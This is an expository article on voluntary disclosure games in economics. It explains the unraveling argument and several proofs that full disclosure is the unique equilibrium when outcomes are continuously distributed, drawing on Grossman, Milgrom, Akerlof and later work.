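# Full Disclosure as the Unique Equilibrium of Voluntary Disclosure Games with Continuous Outcomes

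## The disclosure game and how it came to be studied

In a voluntary disclosure game, a player has proof of an outcome, wants an observer to think well of that outcome, and chooses whether to show the proof. If the outcome comes from a continuous distribution and the player can show the proof without anyone else's consent, the player shows it with probability one in every equilibrium.

The player can prove the outcome but doesn't have to. A player with a poor outcome would rather leave the observer guessing, but the observer has no reason to guess charitably. For example, a house seller who has a surveyor's report and won't share it gives the buyer reason to expect damp. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, call this the best known theory of quality disclosure, but they also describe many markets in which sellers still withhold information, so the game's exact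 assumptions matter.

### The order of moves

Depending on the application, economists call the player a seller, a sender, a firm or a manager, and the observer a buyer, a receiver or the market. The moves are the same in each case.

1. Chance draws an outcome x from a distribution that both parties know. Higher outcomes are better for the player.
2. The player sees x and holds evidence that proves it.
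3. The player shows the evidence or stays silent.
4. The observer forms a belief and pays the expected outcome.

The running example here comes from Jiang's *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University. A manager wants to sell a firm for as much as possible, and the firm's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the manager proves that the value is 0.7, buyers pay 0.7. If the manager stays silent, buyers pay what they expect the firm to be worth given that silence.

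The observer would pay exactly the expected outcome if several risk-neutral buyers were bidding against each other, because they would push the price up to that amount. The price would be the same if a single seller charged the most a risk-neutral buyer would accept, which is close to the arrangement in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981).

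Write s for the belief after silence, meaning the average outcome the observer expects when the player shows nothing:

s = E[x | silence].

The player earns x by showing the evidence and s by staying silent, so showing is better whenever x is greater than s. Silence earns the same s for every outcome, because an observer who sees nothing can't tell a firm worth 0.9 from one worth 0.1. The rules of the game don't fix s, and most of the theory is about how s and the player's choice depend on each other. The value of s depends on which outcomes the observer thinks the player is hiding, and the player decides what to hide by comparing x with s.

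These four moves already assume that showing the evidence costs nothing, that the player always has it and the observer knows this, and that everyone agrees on which outcomes are better. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions of this kind for product markets, including that buyers are alike, that competing sellers don't act strategically towards one another, and that buyers draw the right inference from silence. They describe these assumptions as often strong.

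The game also has only one person deciding whether to disclose. In *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams*, Onuchic and Ramos (2023) study a team that holds the evidence and combines its members' individual choices into a joint decision. They find that equilibria often leave some outcomes hidden.

### Terms

*Hard evidence* is evidence that the player can withhold but can't falsify. A diamond's weight is hard evidence, since anyone with a scale can check it. Grossman contrasts a doctor's medical school and class standing, which a patient can look up, with the statement "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which no third party could verify because "best" is undefined.

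A *continuous distribution* is one in which no single outcome has positive probability. In the running example, the firm has a one in ten chance of being worth between 0.3 and 0.4, but zero chance of being worth exactly 0.37. An *atom* is a single value that has positive probability. If one firm in ten is bankrupt and worth exactly 0, and the others are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the distribution has an atom at 0.

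*Full disclosure* means that the observer learns the outcome with probability one, as happens when the manager proves every value above 0. *Partial disclosure* means that some outcomes stay hidden with positive probability. If the manager proved only values above 0.6, for example, the market would not learn the value six times in ten.

An observer can learn the outcome without seeing the evidence, as the example with the atom shows. If only the bankrupt firms stay silent, buyers can infer from silence that a firm is bankrupt. Disclosure is then full, even though the manager shows nothing one time in ten. In the example without the atom, a value of exactly 0 has probability zero, so the manager's choice at that value doesn't affect any probability. This is why the result for continuous distributions can be that the player *shows* the evidence with probability one, which is stronger than the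 observer learning the outcome.

An *equilibrium* is a plan for the player and a belief for the observer such that the player can't gain by departing from the plan at any outcome and the belief is correct given the plan. The plan "prove values above one half, hide the rest" isn't part of an equilibrium. Silent firms would be worth 0.25 on average, so the observer would value a silent firm at 0.25, and a manager whose firm is worth 0.4 would do better by proving it.

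An event is *on-path* if it has positive probability when everyone follows the equilibrium, and *off-path* if it has probability zero. Silence would be on-path under the failed plan just described, since it would occur half the time. If the manager instead proves every value, silence is off-path, and there are no silent firms whose outcomes the observer could average. The observer still needs a belief about silence, because the manager decides whether to disclose by considering how the observer would respond to silence.

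The problem is larger when the player can make more statements. Grossman points out that with three possible qualities, a seller uses at most three statements in equilibrium. But the seller could always have made some other true statement, and there is no way to tell whether the seller chose well unless that statement has a price too.

For this reason, "equilibrium" here means *sequential equilibrium*, the concept that *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) adopted from David Kreps and Robert Wilson. It requires everyone to act optimally after every message, including messages that nobody sends in equilibrium, so the observer cannot, for example, commit to ignoring evidence.

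### What the player may say

The literature uses two rules for the player's messages. Under the simpler one, which the four moves above follow, the player has a single piece of evidence and either shows it or hides it. Theorists often call this Dye's form, after Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist who used it to study managers who might have nothing to show.

Grossman and Milgrom allow much more in their models, where the player may assert any set of outcomes that contains the true one. The owner of a one-ounce diamond may say that it weighs one ounce, or at least half an ounce, but not that it weighs two. Saying nothing amounts to asserting the set of all possible outcomes, which is true but conveys no information.

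If quality can be 1, 2 or 3, a seller of quality 3 can make four true statements: {3}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. Under show-or-hide, the same seller can make only {3} or {1, 2, 3}.

The richer rule allows vague or partial disclosures, which the observer has to interpret, and silence is the extreme case. Milgrom's salesman has several pieces of data about the product and can report or conceal any of them, which is closer to how selling works. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a chart on which one model is cheaper to own over its lifetime. The buyer might well wonder about the charts the salesman didn't show.

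The choice between the two rules matters less for the main result than one might expect, because the player can always prove the exact outcome under both. Grossman calls that assumption the essence of his argument. Both rules also rest on a strong assumption, which Milgrom acknowledges in his own model, that the buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know" and so can detect that the seller is holding something back. Under the show-or-hide rule, this means the observer knows there is evidence to show.

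Two related kinds of model do not use hard evidence. In *cheap talk*, the player can say anything, true or false, without penalty, so the observer believes a statement only if the player's interests make it credible. In *costly signaling*, the player takes an action that is a greater burden for those with bad outcomes than for those with good ones, and the observer infers the outcome from the action. The standard example is Michael Spence's model, in which talented workers buy more education than others.

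Grossman took care to distinguish his model from Spence's. To interpret a signal, a buyer has to know from experience how it relates to quality across many sellers. When the seller has hard evidence, the buyer can draw a conclusion without that experience, by reasoning that a seller who could prove something better would have done so.

### From lemons to disclosure

The question grew out of Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*, which describes a used-car market where owners know the quality of their cars but can't prove it to buyers. In the paper's example, quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at x, and a buyer values it at 3x/2. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should change hands.

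Suppose the price is p, where p is at most 2. Owners offer only the cars worth p or less to them. The average quality of those cars is p/2, so the average car on offer is worth 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price, and nobody buys. Lowering the price doesn't help, because owners of the better cars withdraw them and average quality falls in proportion. At prices above 2, owners offer all the cars, but the average car is worth only 3/2 to a buyer. No trade takes place at any price, and Akerlof puts the loss at half a unit of utility per car.

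If the owners have hard evidence, however, the owner of a car of quality x can prove its quality and charge anything between x and 3x/2, whatever other owners do. Jiang draws the same connection, observing that verifiable disclosure removes the lemons problem entirely, provided that it is free and the market knows the manager always has the information.

In Akerlof's market, the price reflects average quality, so anyone above the average gets a bad deal and leaves. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered certification as an alternative to leaving, with examples from labor markets. He found that certification "unravels from the top down", starting with the best and moving down the scale. Dranove and Jin credit this note with the first use of the word "unraveling".

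The pattern is close to that of the lemons model, as Viscusi observed. In both, the better participants leave the pool and lower the average quality of those who stay. The welfare effects are very different, though, because a certified worker still gets hired, while the owner of a good car in the lemons market doesn't sell it.

Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, brought the question to company law. They studied tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares from a company's shareholders, and a rule requiring the bidder to state the purpose of the purchase. The case is unusual because the party with the private information is the buyer.

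Later descriptions of their result differ in emphasis. Grossman presents his own 1981 theorem as a generalization of it, which would make the 1980 takeover paper an early version of the full disclosure result. Dranove and Jin cite the takeover paper as showing that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some quality threshold disclose. The two descriptions are compatible because the threshold approaches the worst quality as the cost of disclosure approaches zero.

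Laws against fraud forbid sellers to lie. Grossman began his 1981 paper by asking what is gained by also requiring sellers to volunteer particular facts, through what he calls positive disclosure laws. One argument for these laws was that sellers leave out some facts in order to mislead, even though disclosing them would cost almost nothing.

That is why every statement in his model is true. The model takes the ban on lying as given, and the seller decides only how much of the truth to tell. His second reason for restricting the model this way was that if buyers can check a statement for free after the sale, an honest seller loses nothing by guaranteeing it, and buyers can ignore any claim without a guarantee.

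Grossman thought the answer was fairly obvious under free entry, since good sellers will disclose to set themselves apart from bad ones. Monopoly was the hard case. Buyers know least about new products, and a new product often has a single seller because of a patent or a head start. Grossman found that the monopolist discloses everything, even when he ruled out repeat business and word of mouth to make hiding as tempting as he could.

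He concluded that there are no grounds for compelling disclosure when it is cheap, but warned readers to treat that conclusion with "extreme caution" where disclosure or search is costly. In a footnote, he conceded that disclosure laws have a more practical use, because a house buyer faced with an endless list of possible defects may have no idea what to ask.

Milgrom reached the same result from statistics. His paper is about what it means for one piece of news to be more favorable than another. The disclosure game, which he named the persuasion game, is the third of its four applications, between a model of incentive pay and one of auctions. In the game, a buyer chooses how many units to buy, and the salesman earns a commission that rises with the quantity. The buyer buys more when he expects higher quality, so the salesman wants him to expect the highest quality possible.

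In this model, *full disclosure* means that the report conceals nothing relevant to the buyer's decision, so the salesman can leave out data that wouldn't change the order.

Grossman and Milgrom knew of each other's drafts by the time they published in 1981, though textbook accounts, including Jiang's, describe their discoveries as independent. Grossman calls a 1980 working paper by Milgrom a game-theoretic version of his own argument, and Milgrom writes that his proof is essentially Grossman's with a slightly different notion of equilibrium.

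## The unraveling argument with a finite list of outcomes

Suppose the firm in the running example can be worth only 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, each with probability 1/5. With so few outcomes, we can follow the argument for full disclosure from start to finish.

If the manager stays silent whatever the firm is worth, buyers learn nothing from silence and pay the average of the five values, which is 2. A manager whose firm is worth 3 or 4 would do better by proving it. A manager whose firm is worth 2 gets the same price either way and has no reason to disclose yet.

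Buyers can work this out too, so they infer from silence that the firm is worth 0, 1 or 2, and they pay 1. At that price, a manager whose firm is worth 2 would rather prove it. That leaves 0 and 1, so the price of a silent firm drops to 0.5, and the manager of a firm worth 1 discloses as well. Buyers then know that a silent firm is worth 0 and pay nothing for it, so the manager of a worthless firm gets 0 whether or not they disclose.

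These rounds are steps in an argument and take no time in the game. The manager decides once, and in equilibrium no buyer pays 2, 1 or 0.5 for a silent firm. Only the final step describes an equilibrium, because at every earlier step some manager would gain by disclosing.

### Why the order of elimination does not matter

In the example, everyone who stood to gain disclosed at once. Another common version of the argument goes one outcome at a time from the top, as Philip Bond and Yao Zeng do in *Silence is Safest* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The firm with the best news discloses first, then the firm with the second-best news, and so on. With the five values above, the price of a silent firm falls from 2 to 1.5 when the firm with value 4 discloses, then to 1, 0.5 and finally 0. This takes four rounds instead of three and gives the same result.

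The argument also works if managers disclose in a more haphazard order. Suppose a manager whose firm is worth 3 discloses first, while one whose firm is worth 4 stays silent. The possible values of a silent firm are then 0, 1, 2 and 4, with an average of 1.75, so a manager whose firm is worth 2 gains by disclosing. If that manager discloses next, the average falls to about 1.67. The manager with a firm worth 4 still gains by disclosing, which lowers the average to 0.5, and the manager with a firm worth 1 then discloses as before.

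A manager gains by disclosing only if the outcome is above the silent group's average, so each disclosure lowers that average and, with it, the price of a silent firm. A manager who had a reason to disclose in an early round therefore still has it later, and no one who has disclosed wants to return to silence. The process can't stop while the silent group contains different outcomes, because the highest is above the average. A manager with outcome 0 never has a reason to disclose, because no average of these values is below 0. So whatever order managers disclose in, only outcome 0 remains undisclosed.

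The probabilities don't affect the end point either. Suppose the firm is worth 4 with probability 96% and each of the other values with probability 1%. If everyone is silent, buyers pay 3.9, which benefits a manager whose firm is worth 3. But the manager of a firm worth 4 can still gain 0.1 by proving it, and after that buyers pay only 1.5 for a silent firm. The argument here depends on that manager disclosing for a gain of only 0.1, so a disclosure cost of 0.2 would stop it at the first step.

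Bond and Zeng themselves think the prediction of full disclosure is overstated, citing defendants who stay silent and politicians who withhold their tax returns. They don't dispute the elimination, but their explanation drops one of its premises, that the player knows what the observer would like to see.

### Grossman's box of apples

The argument also works under Grossman's richer rule, which lets the seller be vague. In his example, a box is big enough to hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are in it.

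Suppose the seller promises on the label that the box holds at least six apples. If it held more than six, the seller could have promised the higher number and charged more, so buyers conclude that it holds exactly six. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty, since a seller with any apples would have promised at least that many.

Buyers can interpret odder statements the same way. If a seller says the quality is the third, sixth or seventh on a list running from worst to best, buyers can rule out the seventh, because a seller with that quality would have earned more by proving it. They can then rule out the sixth for the same reason, so they pay what the third quality is worth.

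Grossman's formal proof doesn't go through rounds. He assumes that some information stays hidden and derives a contradiction. Let p_i be the price a buyer would pay for an item known to have quality i, and number the qualities so that p_1 < p_2 < p_3 and so on. (Two qualities that command the same price count as one, since the buyer doesn't care which it is.)

1. A seller of quality i can always prove it and collect p_i. Whatever this seller says in equilibrium must therefore bring in at least p_i.
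2. Suppose that a seller of quality i and a seller of some worse quality j would make the same statement. Buyers can't tell the two apart, so they pay a single price P.
3. At P, the buyer is just willing to buy. Since the two qualities are worth different amounts, the buyer comes out ahead if the quality is i and behind if it is j.
4. A buyer who comes out ahead with quality i has paid less than p_i for it. So P is less than p_i, which contradicts step 1.

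When sellers of more than two qualities make the same statement, the same argument applies to the best of them. If items worth 10 and 6 are equally likely and their sellers say the same thing, a risk-neutral buyer pays 8, so the better seller loses 2 by not proving the quality. A risk-averse buyer would pay less than 8, so the better seller would lose more. The proof therefore doesn't need to assume that buyers pay exactly the average.

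Every seller therefore receives exactly p_i, the price under full information. Grossman also checks that such an equilibrium exists. If buyers assume that each seller has the worst quality consistent with the seller's statement, no seller can gain by being vague.

The proof uses the seller's evidence only at step 1. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021) point out in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* that the other available statements don't matter, as long as each seller can prove the exact quality. Proof of a minimum quality would be enough. A seller who can prove that a box holds at least six apples is sure to get the price of six, even if they can't prove that there isn't a seventh.

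### What is unique

Every equilibrium gives the observer the same information and the player the same payoff at each outcome, but the player's behavior can differ. In the example with five values, the manager of a worthless firm may prove that it is worthless, stay silent, or toss a coin to decide. Silence occurs one time in five if this manager always stays silent, and one time in ten if the manager tosses a coin. Disclosure is full in both cases.

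With a finite list of outcomes, we can't conclude that the player always shows the evidence. The player may stay silent with any probability from zero up to the probability of the worst outcome. If there are n equally likely outcomes, that limit is 1/n, or 20% for five outcomes and 1% for a hundred.

Grossman's richer rule also gives the other sellers some freedom. No seller can use a statement that fits a worse quality, because a seller of that quality would then make the same statement and collect the higher price. A seller can use any statement whose lowest quality is the true one. With qualities 1 to 4, a seller of quality 4 has to say {4}, a seller of quality 3 can say {3} or {3, 4}, a seller of quality 2 has four suitable statements, and a seller of quality 1 can make any of eight true statements. These choices combine into 64 different plans for the seller, all of which lead to the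 same prices.

Li and Schipper (2020), in *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, allow for this in their definition of unraveling. They require only that the lowest quality in the seller's message be the true one and that the buyer act on it. Theorists sometimes call the equilibrium of such a game unique without qualification. Heifetz and colleagues, for example, use the word for a 1986 result by Milgrom and John Roberts, in which the seller may certify any range that starts at the true quality. The uniqueness there applies to the information that reaches the buyer.

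### How much reasoning the argument takes

Players in an equilibrium have correct beliefs by definition, so an equilibrium proof doesn't need to explain how they formed them. Correct beliefs are a lot to assume of two strangers who meet once. Heifetz and colleagues observe that theorists usually prove the result with sequential equilibrium and offer the round-by-round story as informal intuition. Heifetz and colleagues turned that story into a proof, using a procedure they call prudent rationalizability.

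At each level, the procedure removes any plan that a rational and cautious person wouldn't follow, given the plans the other side might still use. A cautious person gives some probability to every possibility that earlier levels haven't ruled out.

Li and Schipper apply this procedure to a game in which quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The buyer does best by buying a number of units equal to the quality, while the seller wants to sell as many units as possible.

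| Level | Who reasons | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | On exact proof of a quality, buy that number of units |
| 2 | Seller | With quality 4, prove it |
| 3 | Buyer | Any vaguer message comes from quality 3 or lower |
| 4 | Seller | With quality 3, rule out 1 and 2 |
| 5 | Buyer | A message that leaves 1 or 2 open comes from quality 2 or lower |
| 6 | Seller | With quality 2, rule out 1 |
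| 7 | Buyer | A message that leaves 1 open comes from quality 1 |

With only two qualities, the seller needs two levels and the buyer three. Each additional quality raises both counts by two, so with n qualities the seller needs 2n − 2 levels and the buyer 2n − 1. Heifetz and colleagues prove by induction that this holds for any n. The counts are 8 and 9 for the firm with five possible values, and 200 and 201 for the box of apples, which has 101 possible contents.

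The five firm values at the start needed only three rounds because everyone agreed on the exact price of silence in each round, so several outcomes could leave together. When evenly spaced outcomes are equally likely, about half of the silent group leaves each round, and even the box of apples takes only seven rounds. If people know only that the others are rational and cautious, buyers might hold almost any belief about who is silent. Then only the best remaining outcome is certain to leave in each round, and the elimination takes n − 1 rounds.

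A longer list requires each side to reason through more levels of what the other side thinks, because each conclusion depends on the one before. A manager whose firm is worth 1 has to expect buyers to realize that a firm worth 2 would have disclosed. Buyers will realize this only if they think the manager of a firm worth 2 expected them to reason the same way about a firm worth 3, and so on up to 4. Economists usually assume *common knowledge of rationality*, meaning that both sides are rational, both know it, both know that they know it, and so on without end. For a list of n outcomes, 2n − 1 levels are enough, but when n is large, that is still more than most people manage in other games.

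But common knowledge of rationality alone doesn't guarantee unraveling. Suppose a manager whose firm is worth 4 is certain that buyers will pay 4 for a silent firm, so staying silent costs the manager nothing. Suppose also that buyers are certain that only managers with firms worth 4 stay silent, because they think all the others expect a low price for silence and prove their values instead. The buyers then pay 4. Everyone is acting rationally given these beliefs, and can believe that everyone else is too, so the unraveling never starts.

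Heifetz and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that players are cautious. If the manager of the firm worth 4 sees even a small chance that buyers will pay less when the manager stays silent, proving the value is strictly better, and the first step holds. Li and Schipper conclude that unraveling requires both the long chain of reasoning and some skepticism. A cautious buyer who stops at level 1 might still buy three units from a seller who has said nothing.

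Caution also breaks the tie at the bottom of the list. If the manager of a worthless firm thinks there is any chance that a buyer will pay more than 0 for the firm when the manager stays silent, silence is strictly better than proving that the firm is worthless. In Li and Schipper's game, the procedure leaves a single message for each quality. A seller of quality 4 proves it, sellers of qualities 3 and 2 each promise at least their own quality, as Grossman's apple seller does, and a seller of quality 1 says nothing.

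## The proof for continuously distributed outcomes

Working down from the best outcome requires a second-best outcome, and none exists when a firm can be worth any amount between 0 and 1. For any value below 1, such as 0.99, there is a higher value that is still below 1, such as 0.995.

The proof can't start from the highest value either. A firm is worth exactly 1 with probability zero, so if only the manager of such a firm disclosed, silent firms would still be worth 0.5 on average. The price of a silent firm wouldn't change, and no other manager would have a new reason to disclose.

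Grossman's proof by contradiction also needs a small repair. It relies on the highest quality among those that share a statement, but a silent group may have no highest quality. For example, if the silent firms are all those worth less than 0.5, none of them is the most valuable.

### Why the elimination never ends

Managers can still leave the silent group many at a time. If everyone is silent, buyers pay 0.5, so every manager whose firm is worth more than 0.5 discloses. The remaining silent firms are worth 0.25 on average, so those worth more than 0.25 disclose next, and then those worth more than 0.125.

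Each round halves the threshold. After k rounds, the silent firms are those worth less than 1/2^k, and because values are spread evenly, they make up a share 1/2^k of all firms. Less than 1% of firms are silent after seven rounds and about one in a million after twenty, but some remain silent after any finite number of rounds.

Smith's Stanford slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate the same argument with students' grades, spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 disclose. The others average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would rather disclose. If they do, the remaining students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 want to disclose as well. The example ends with "And so on and so forth", which is fair as intuition, but a proof must show where this endless process leads.

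When values are evenly spread, any firm worth more than 0 is worth more than 1/2^k for some k, so its manager discloses in some round. Only the manager of a firm worth exactly 0 never discloses.

The silent share shrinks at a different rate under other distributions. Suppose the probability that a firm is worth less than x is x^9, so that most firms are worth nearly 1. The firms below a threshold t are worth 0.9t on average, so each round lowers the threshold by only a tenth. The silent share still falls by about 61% a round, because so many firms lie just below the threshold. If the probability is x^(1/9) instead, most firms are nearly worthless. Each round then cuts the threshold by nine tenths but the silent share by only about 23%. A proof for every distribution would have to show that the thresholds can't level off above the lowest outcome.

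Another approach is to approximate the continuum with n equally likely values, though this only suggests the result and doesn't prove it. The player stays silent at most 1/n of the time, and this bound goes to zero as n grows, but a game with infinitely many outcomes can have equilibria that don't resemble those of any finite version. Other finite methods in this field have the same problem. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that an earlier algorithm for computing equilibrium payoffs doesn't apply when the set of possible evidence is infinite.

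### The averaging proof

Examining an equilibrium directly is simpler than arguing in rounds. Suppose the outcome x has a continuous distribution with a finite average, and the player always holds the evidence and can show it for free. Then in every equilibrium the player stays silent with probability zero.

Let N be the set of outcomes at which the player stays silent. Suppose N has positive probability, and let m be the average outcome in N.

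1. Silence is on-path, so the observer's belief about it is correct, and the player earns m by staying silent.
2. A player with an outcome above m would earn more by showing the evidence. So no outcome in N is above m.
3. Since m is the average of N and nothing in N is above it, nothing in N can be below it either, apart from outcomes whose total probability is zero. So almost every outcome in N equals m.
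4. The outcome is therefore exactly m with positive probability. But a continuous distribution gives every single value probability zero, which is a contradiction. So N has probability zero.

Step 3 holds because m is the average value of the silent firms and, by step 2, none of them is worth more than m. If one silent firm in ten were worth 0.09 less than m, the other nine would have to be worth 0.01 more than m on average, which is impossible. In general, m − x is never negative on N and averages zero there, so it equals zero with probability one.

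The silent set can have any shape. Suppose managers plan to hide values between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.7. Silent firms are then worth about 0.42 on average, so managers in the upper group gain by disclosing. Once the upper group discloses, the average falls to 0.3, and managers with values between 0.3 and 0.4 gain by disclosing too.

A narrower set of silent firms makes the gain from disclosing smaller but doesn't remove it. If only firms worth between 0.500 and 0.501 stayed silent, buyers would pay 0.5005 for them, and half of their managers could do better by disclosing, though by no more than 0.0005.

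The player might also randomize between disclosure and silence at some outcomes. Let q(x) be the probability of silence at outcome x. The belief after silence, s, is the average outcome weighted by q(x). A player with an outcome above s strictly prefers to disclose, so q(x) is zero whenever x is above s. A weighted average of numbers no greater than s can equal s only if all the weight is on s. As before, that outcome has probability zero under a continuous distribution.

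The proof doesn't assume that outcomes are evenly spread, or even that their distribution has a density. It does assume that the player is free to disclose when step 2 shows a gain from doing so. In Onuchic and Ramos's model, a team can stay silent about an outcome that one member would gain from disclosing, because that member may be unable to make the team disclose it.

### The same argument with a threshold

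Textbooks often give a version with a threshold, t, above which the player discloses and below which the player stays silent. The threshold equals the belief after silence, which has to be correct, so an equilibrium in which the player is sometimes silent requires

t = E[x | x below t].

Smith shows that no such t exists above the lowest outcome, a. Let f be the density of x and F(t) the probability that x is at most t. With both integrals running from a to t,

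E[x | x ≤ t] = (1/F(t)) ∫ x f(x) dx < (1/F(t)) ∫ t f(x) dx = t.

The second integral replaces every outcome below t with t itself, which can only raise the average. When outcomes are spread evenly from a to b, the average outcome below t is (a + t)/2. Smith plots this average and t on the same graph, and the two lines meet only at a.

Integrating by parts gives the exact gap between them:

t − E[x | x ≤ t] = (1/F(t)) ∫ F(x) dx,

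where the integral again runs from a to t. This is how much a player with outcome t would gain by disclosing if everyone below t stayed silent. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1 the gap is t/2, and for the distribution with x^9 it is t/10. It is positive for every t above a, since F is positive there.

Because of this gap, the thresholds fall all the way to a as the rounds continue without end. They keep falling but never go below a, so they approach some limit. If that limit were above a, the average below it would be lower than the limit by a fixed amount. A threshold close enough to the limit would then be followed by one below the limit, which is impossible because a falling sequence never goes below its limit.

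Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) give a more general test in *Random Disclosure Costs*, where managers have a private and possibly random cost of disclosing. The test compares each positive price y that buyers might pay for a silent firm with the average value of the firms whose managers would stay silent at that price. They prove that where full disclosure is an equilibrium, it is the only one if and only if this average is less than y for every y at which any manager would stay silent. When disclosure is free, the average is E[x | x < y], which is always less than y, so the condition always holds. A disclosure cost can keep some firms worth more than y silent, and these firms can raise the average to y.

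### Milgrom's Proposition 6

Milgrom's proof compares two averages over all outcomes, including those at which the salesman discloses. It also allows for data that don't determine the product's quality. The salesman sees data x about the quality θ and reports a set that contains x. His report when the data are x is r(x).

The buyer pays a price p per unit and gets θF(q) − pq from buying q units, where θ is quality and F(q) is the benefit from q units, not a probability. Each further unit adds no more benefit than the one before, and the best order satisfies E[θ]F′(q) = p. When the buyer expects higher quality, F′(q) has to be lower for the equation to hold, so the order has to be larger.

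Milgrom states three conditions for an equilibrium. First, the buyer orders the best quantity after every possible report, given what the buyer concludes from it. Second, the salesman makes the true report that brings the largest order. Third, for each report that the salesman's plan uses, the buyer's conclusion matches the data that lead the salesman to make that report. By Proposition 6, the salesman conceals nothing relevant to the order in any such equilibrium. The proof has five steps.

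1. The salesman can always report the exact data, so the report r(x) must bring in at least as large an order as the exact data would.
2. A larger order means that the buyer expects higher quality. So the quality expected from the exact data is no higher than the quality the buyer expects after r(x).
3. The buyer's conclusions are correct, so E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x.
4. Averaged over all possible data, both sides equal E[θ]. This is the law of iterated expectations, by which the average of someone's later estimates equals their estimate now.
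5. If one quantity is never greater than another and the two have the same average, they are equal with probability one. So the buyer expects the same quality after the report as after seeing all the data.

In the running example, the data are the firm's value. Suppose buyers paid 0.4 for a silent firm. Managers of firms worth less than 0.4 would stay silent and get 0.4, and the others would disclose and get their firm's true value. The average price would be 0.58, but the average firm is worth only 0.5, so buyers would overpay by an average of 0.08 per firm. Buyers with correct beliefs don't overpay on average. If buyers pay s for a silent firm, the average price is (1 + s²)/2, which equals 0.5 only when s is 0.

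Bertomeu and colleagues use the same accounting to prove that when the manager may have no evidence to show, there is only one equilibrium price for a firm whose manager stays silent. If there were two, the average price across all firms would be greater in the equilibrium with the higher one, but in both equilibria it must equal the average value of a firm. They point out that the argument doesn't require the outcome to have a density.

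Step 2 assumes that the order rises with every improvement in expected quality, however small. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) identifies this as a crucial assumption of the full disclosure result. If the buyer had to order by the crate, slightly better data might not change the order, in which case the salesman would lose nothing by hiding them. Milgrom rules this out by assuming that F has no kinks, so the marginal benefit never jumps, and that the first bit of the product is so valuable that a buyer who expects any positive quality orders something.

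Steps 4 and 5 work for any distribution. Milgrom earlier lets the data have either a density or discrete values, each with positive probability, and the law of iterated expectations holds in both cases, so the proposition covers a test with five possible scores as well as a continuous measurement.

In the published proof, Milgrom writes that the two averages would differ if the inequality were "ever strict". That is true when every possible value of the data has positive probability. But with continuous data, a strict inequality at a single value doesn't change either average, so "ever strict" has to mean "strict with positive probability".

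### What continuity adds

Under Proposition 6, the buyer learns everything relevant, but the salesman may show nothing when the data are as bad as possible. To conclude that the salesman shows the data with probability one, we also need step 4 of the averaging proof, the only step in that proof that uses continuity.

The first three steps hold for every distribution and imply that if silence has positive probability, the silent outcomes all equal the same value m. This must be the lowest possible value. If worse outcomes could occur, players who had them would also stay silent to receive m, and the silent outcomes would no longer all be equal.

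So silence can have positive probability only if the lowest outcome does. A continuous distribution rules that out, but the result holds for any distribution in which the lowest outcome has probability zero, even if higher outcomes have positive probability. Suppose one firm in ten is worth exactly 0.5 and the rest are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If only the firms worth 0.5 stayed silent, buyers would pay 0.5 for a silent firm, so every manager with a less valuable firm would stay silent too. The average value of a silent firm would then fall to about 0.3, and the managers of the firms worth 0.5 would disclose.

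| Distribution of firm values | Probability of silence in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Five equally likely values | Anything from 0 to 20% |
| A hundred equally likely values | Anything from 0 to 1% |
| One firm in ten worth 0, the rest spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Anything from 0 to 10% |
| One firm in ten worth 0.5, the rest spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| All firms spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0 |

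The observer learns the value with probability one in all five cases. Onuchic and Ramos include the exception for finite lists in their definition of full disclosure, which allows one outcome to go undisclosed.

The outcome the observer cares about must be continuously distributed, and it may differ from the raw data. Suppose a furnace's test reading is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10. Any furnace with a reading below 2 is worthless to the buyer, and above 2 a higher reading means a better furnace. The reading has a continuous distribution, but one furnace in five is worth exactly nothing. The sellers of those furnaces can all stay silent in equilibrium. Buyers would infer from silence that the furnace is worthless, and its exact reading wouldn't change what they pay.

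### What "unique" covers

As with a finite list of outcomes, every equilibrium gives the observer the same information and the player the same payoff, but now there can be exceptions on a set of outcomes with probability zero. Equilibria can still differ in several other ways.

Authors deal differently with the tie at the worst outcome. Smith defines equilibrium so that an indifferent firm discloses, so he can state that the firm "always" discloses. Bertomeu and colleagues also assume that indifferent managers disclose, but they define unraveling as disclosure "almost surely", or with probability one, so the tie doesn't affect whether unraveling occurs.

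The messages aren't unique either, since every manager can still promise a minimum value instead of proving the exact one under Grossman's richer rule. The player is therefore guaranteed to show the evidence with probability one only under the show-or-hide rule. Under the richer rule, we can say only that the observer learns what the evidence would have shown.

*A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) allows even more varied messages, because the sender can add any amount of unverifiable talk to a piece of evidence. Each piece of evidence then comes in infinitely many versions that prove the same thing. Wu calls disclosure full if the receiver always takes the action it would take if it knew the true state, so two states that call for the same action can remain indistinguishable. For a finite list of states, Wu proves that every equilibrium has full disclosure in this sense if the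 sender can prove any true statement, the sender always prefers a higher action, and each increase in the action is worth less to the receiver than the one before.

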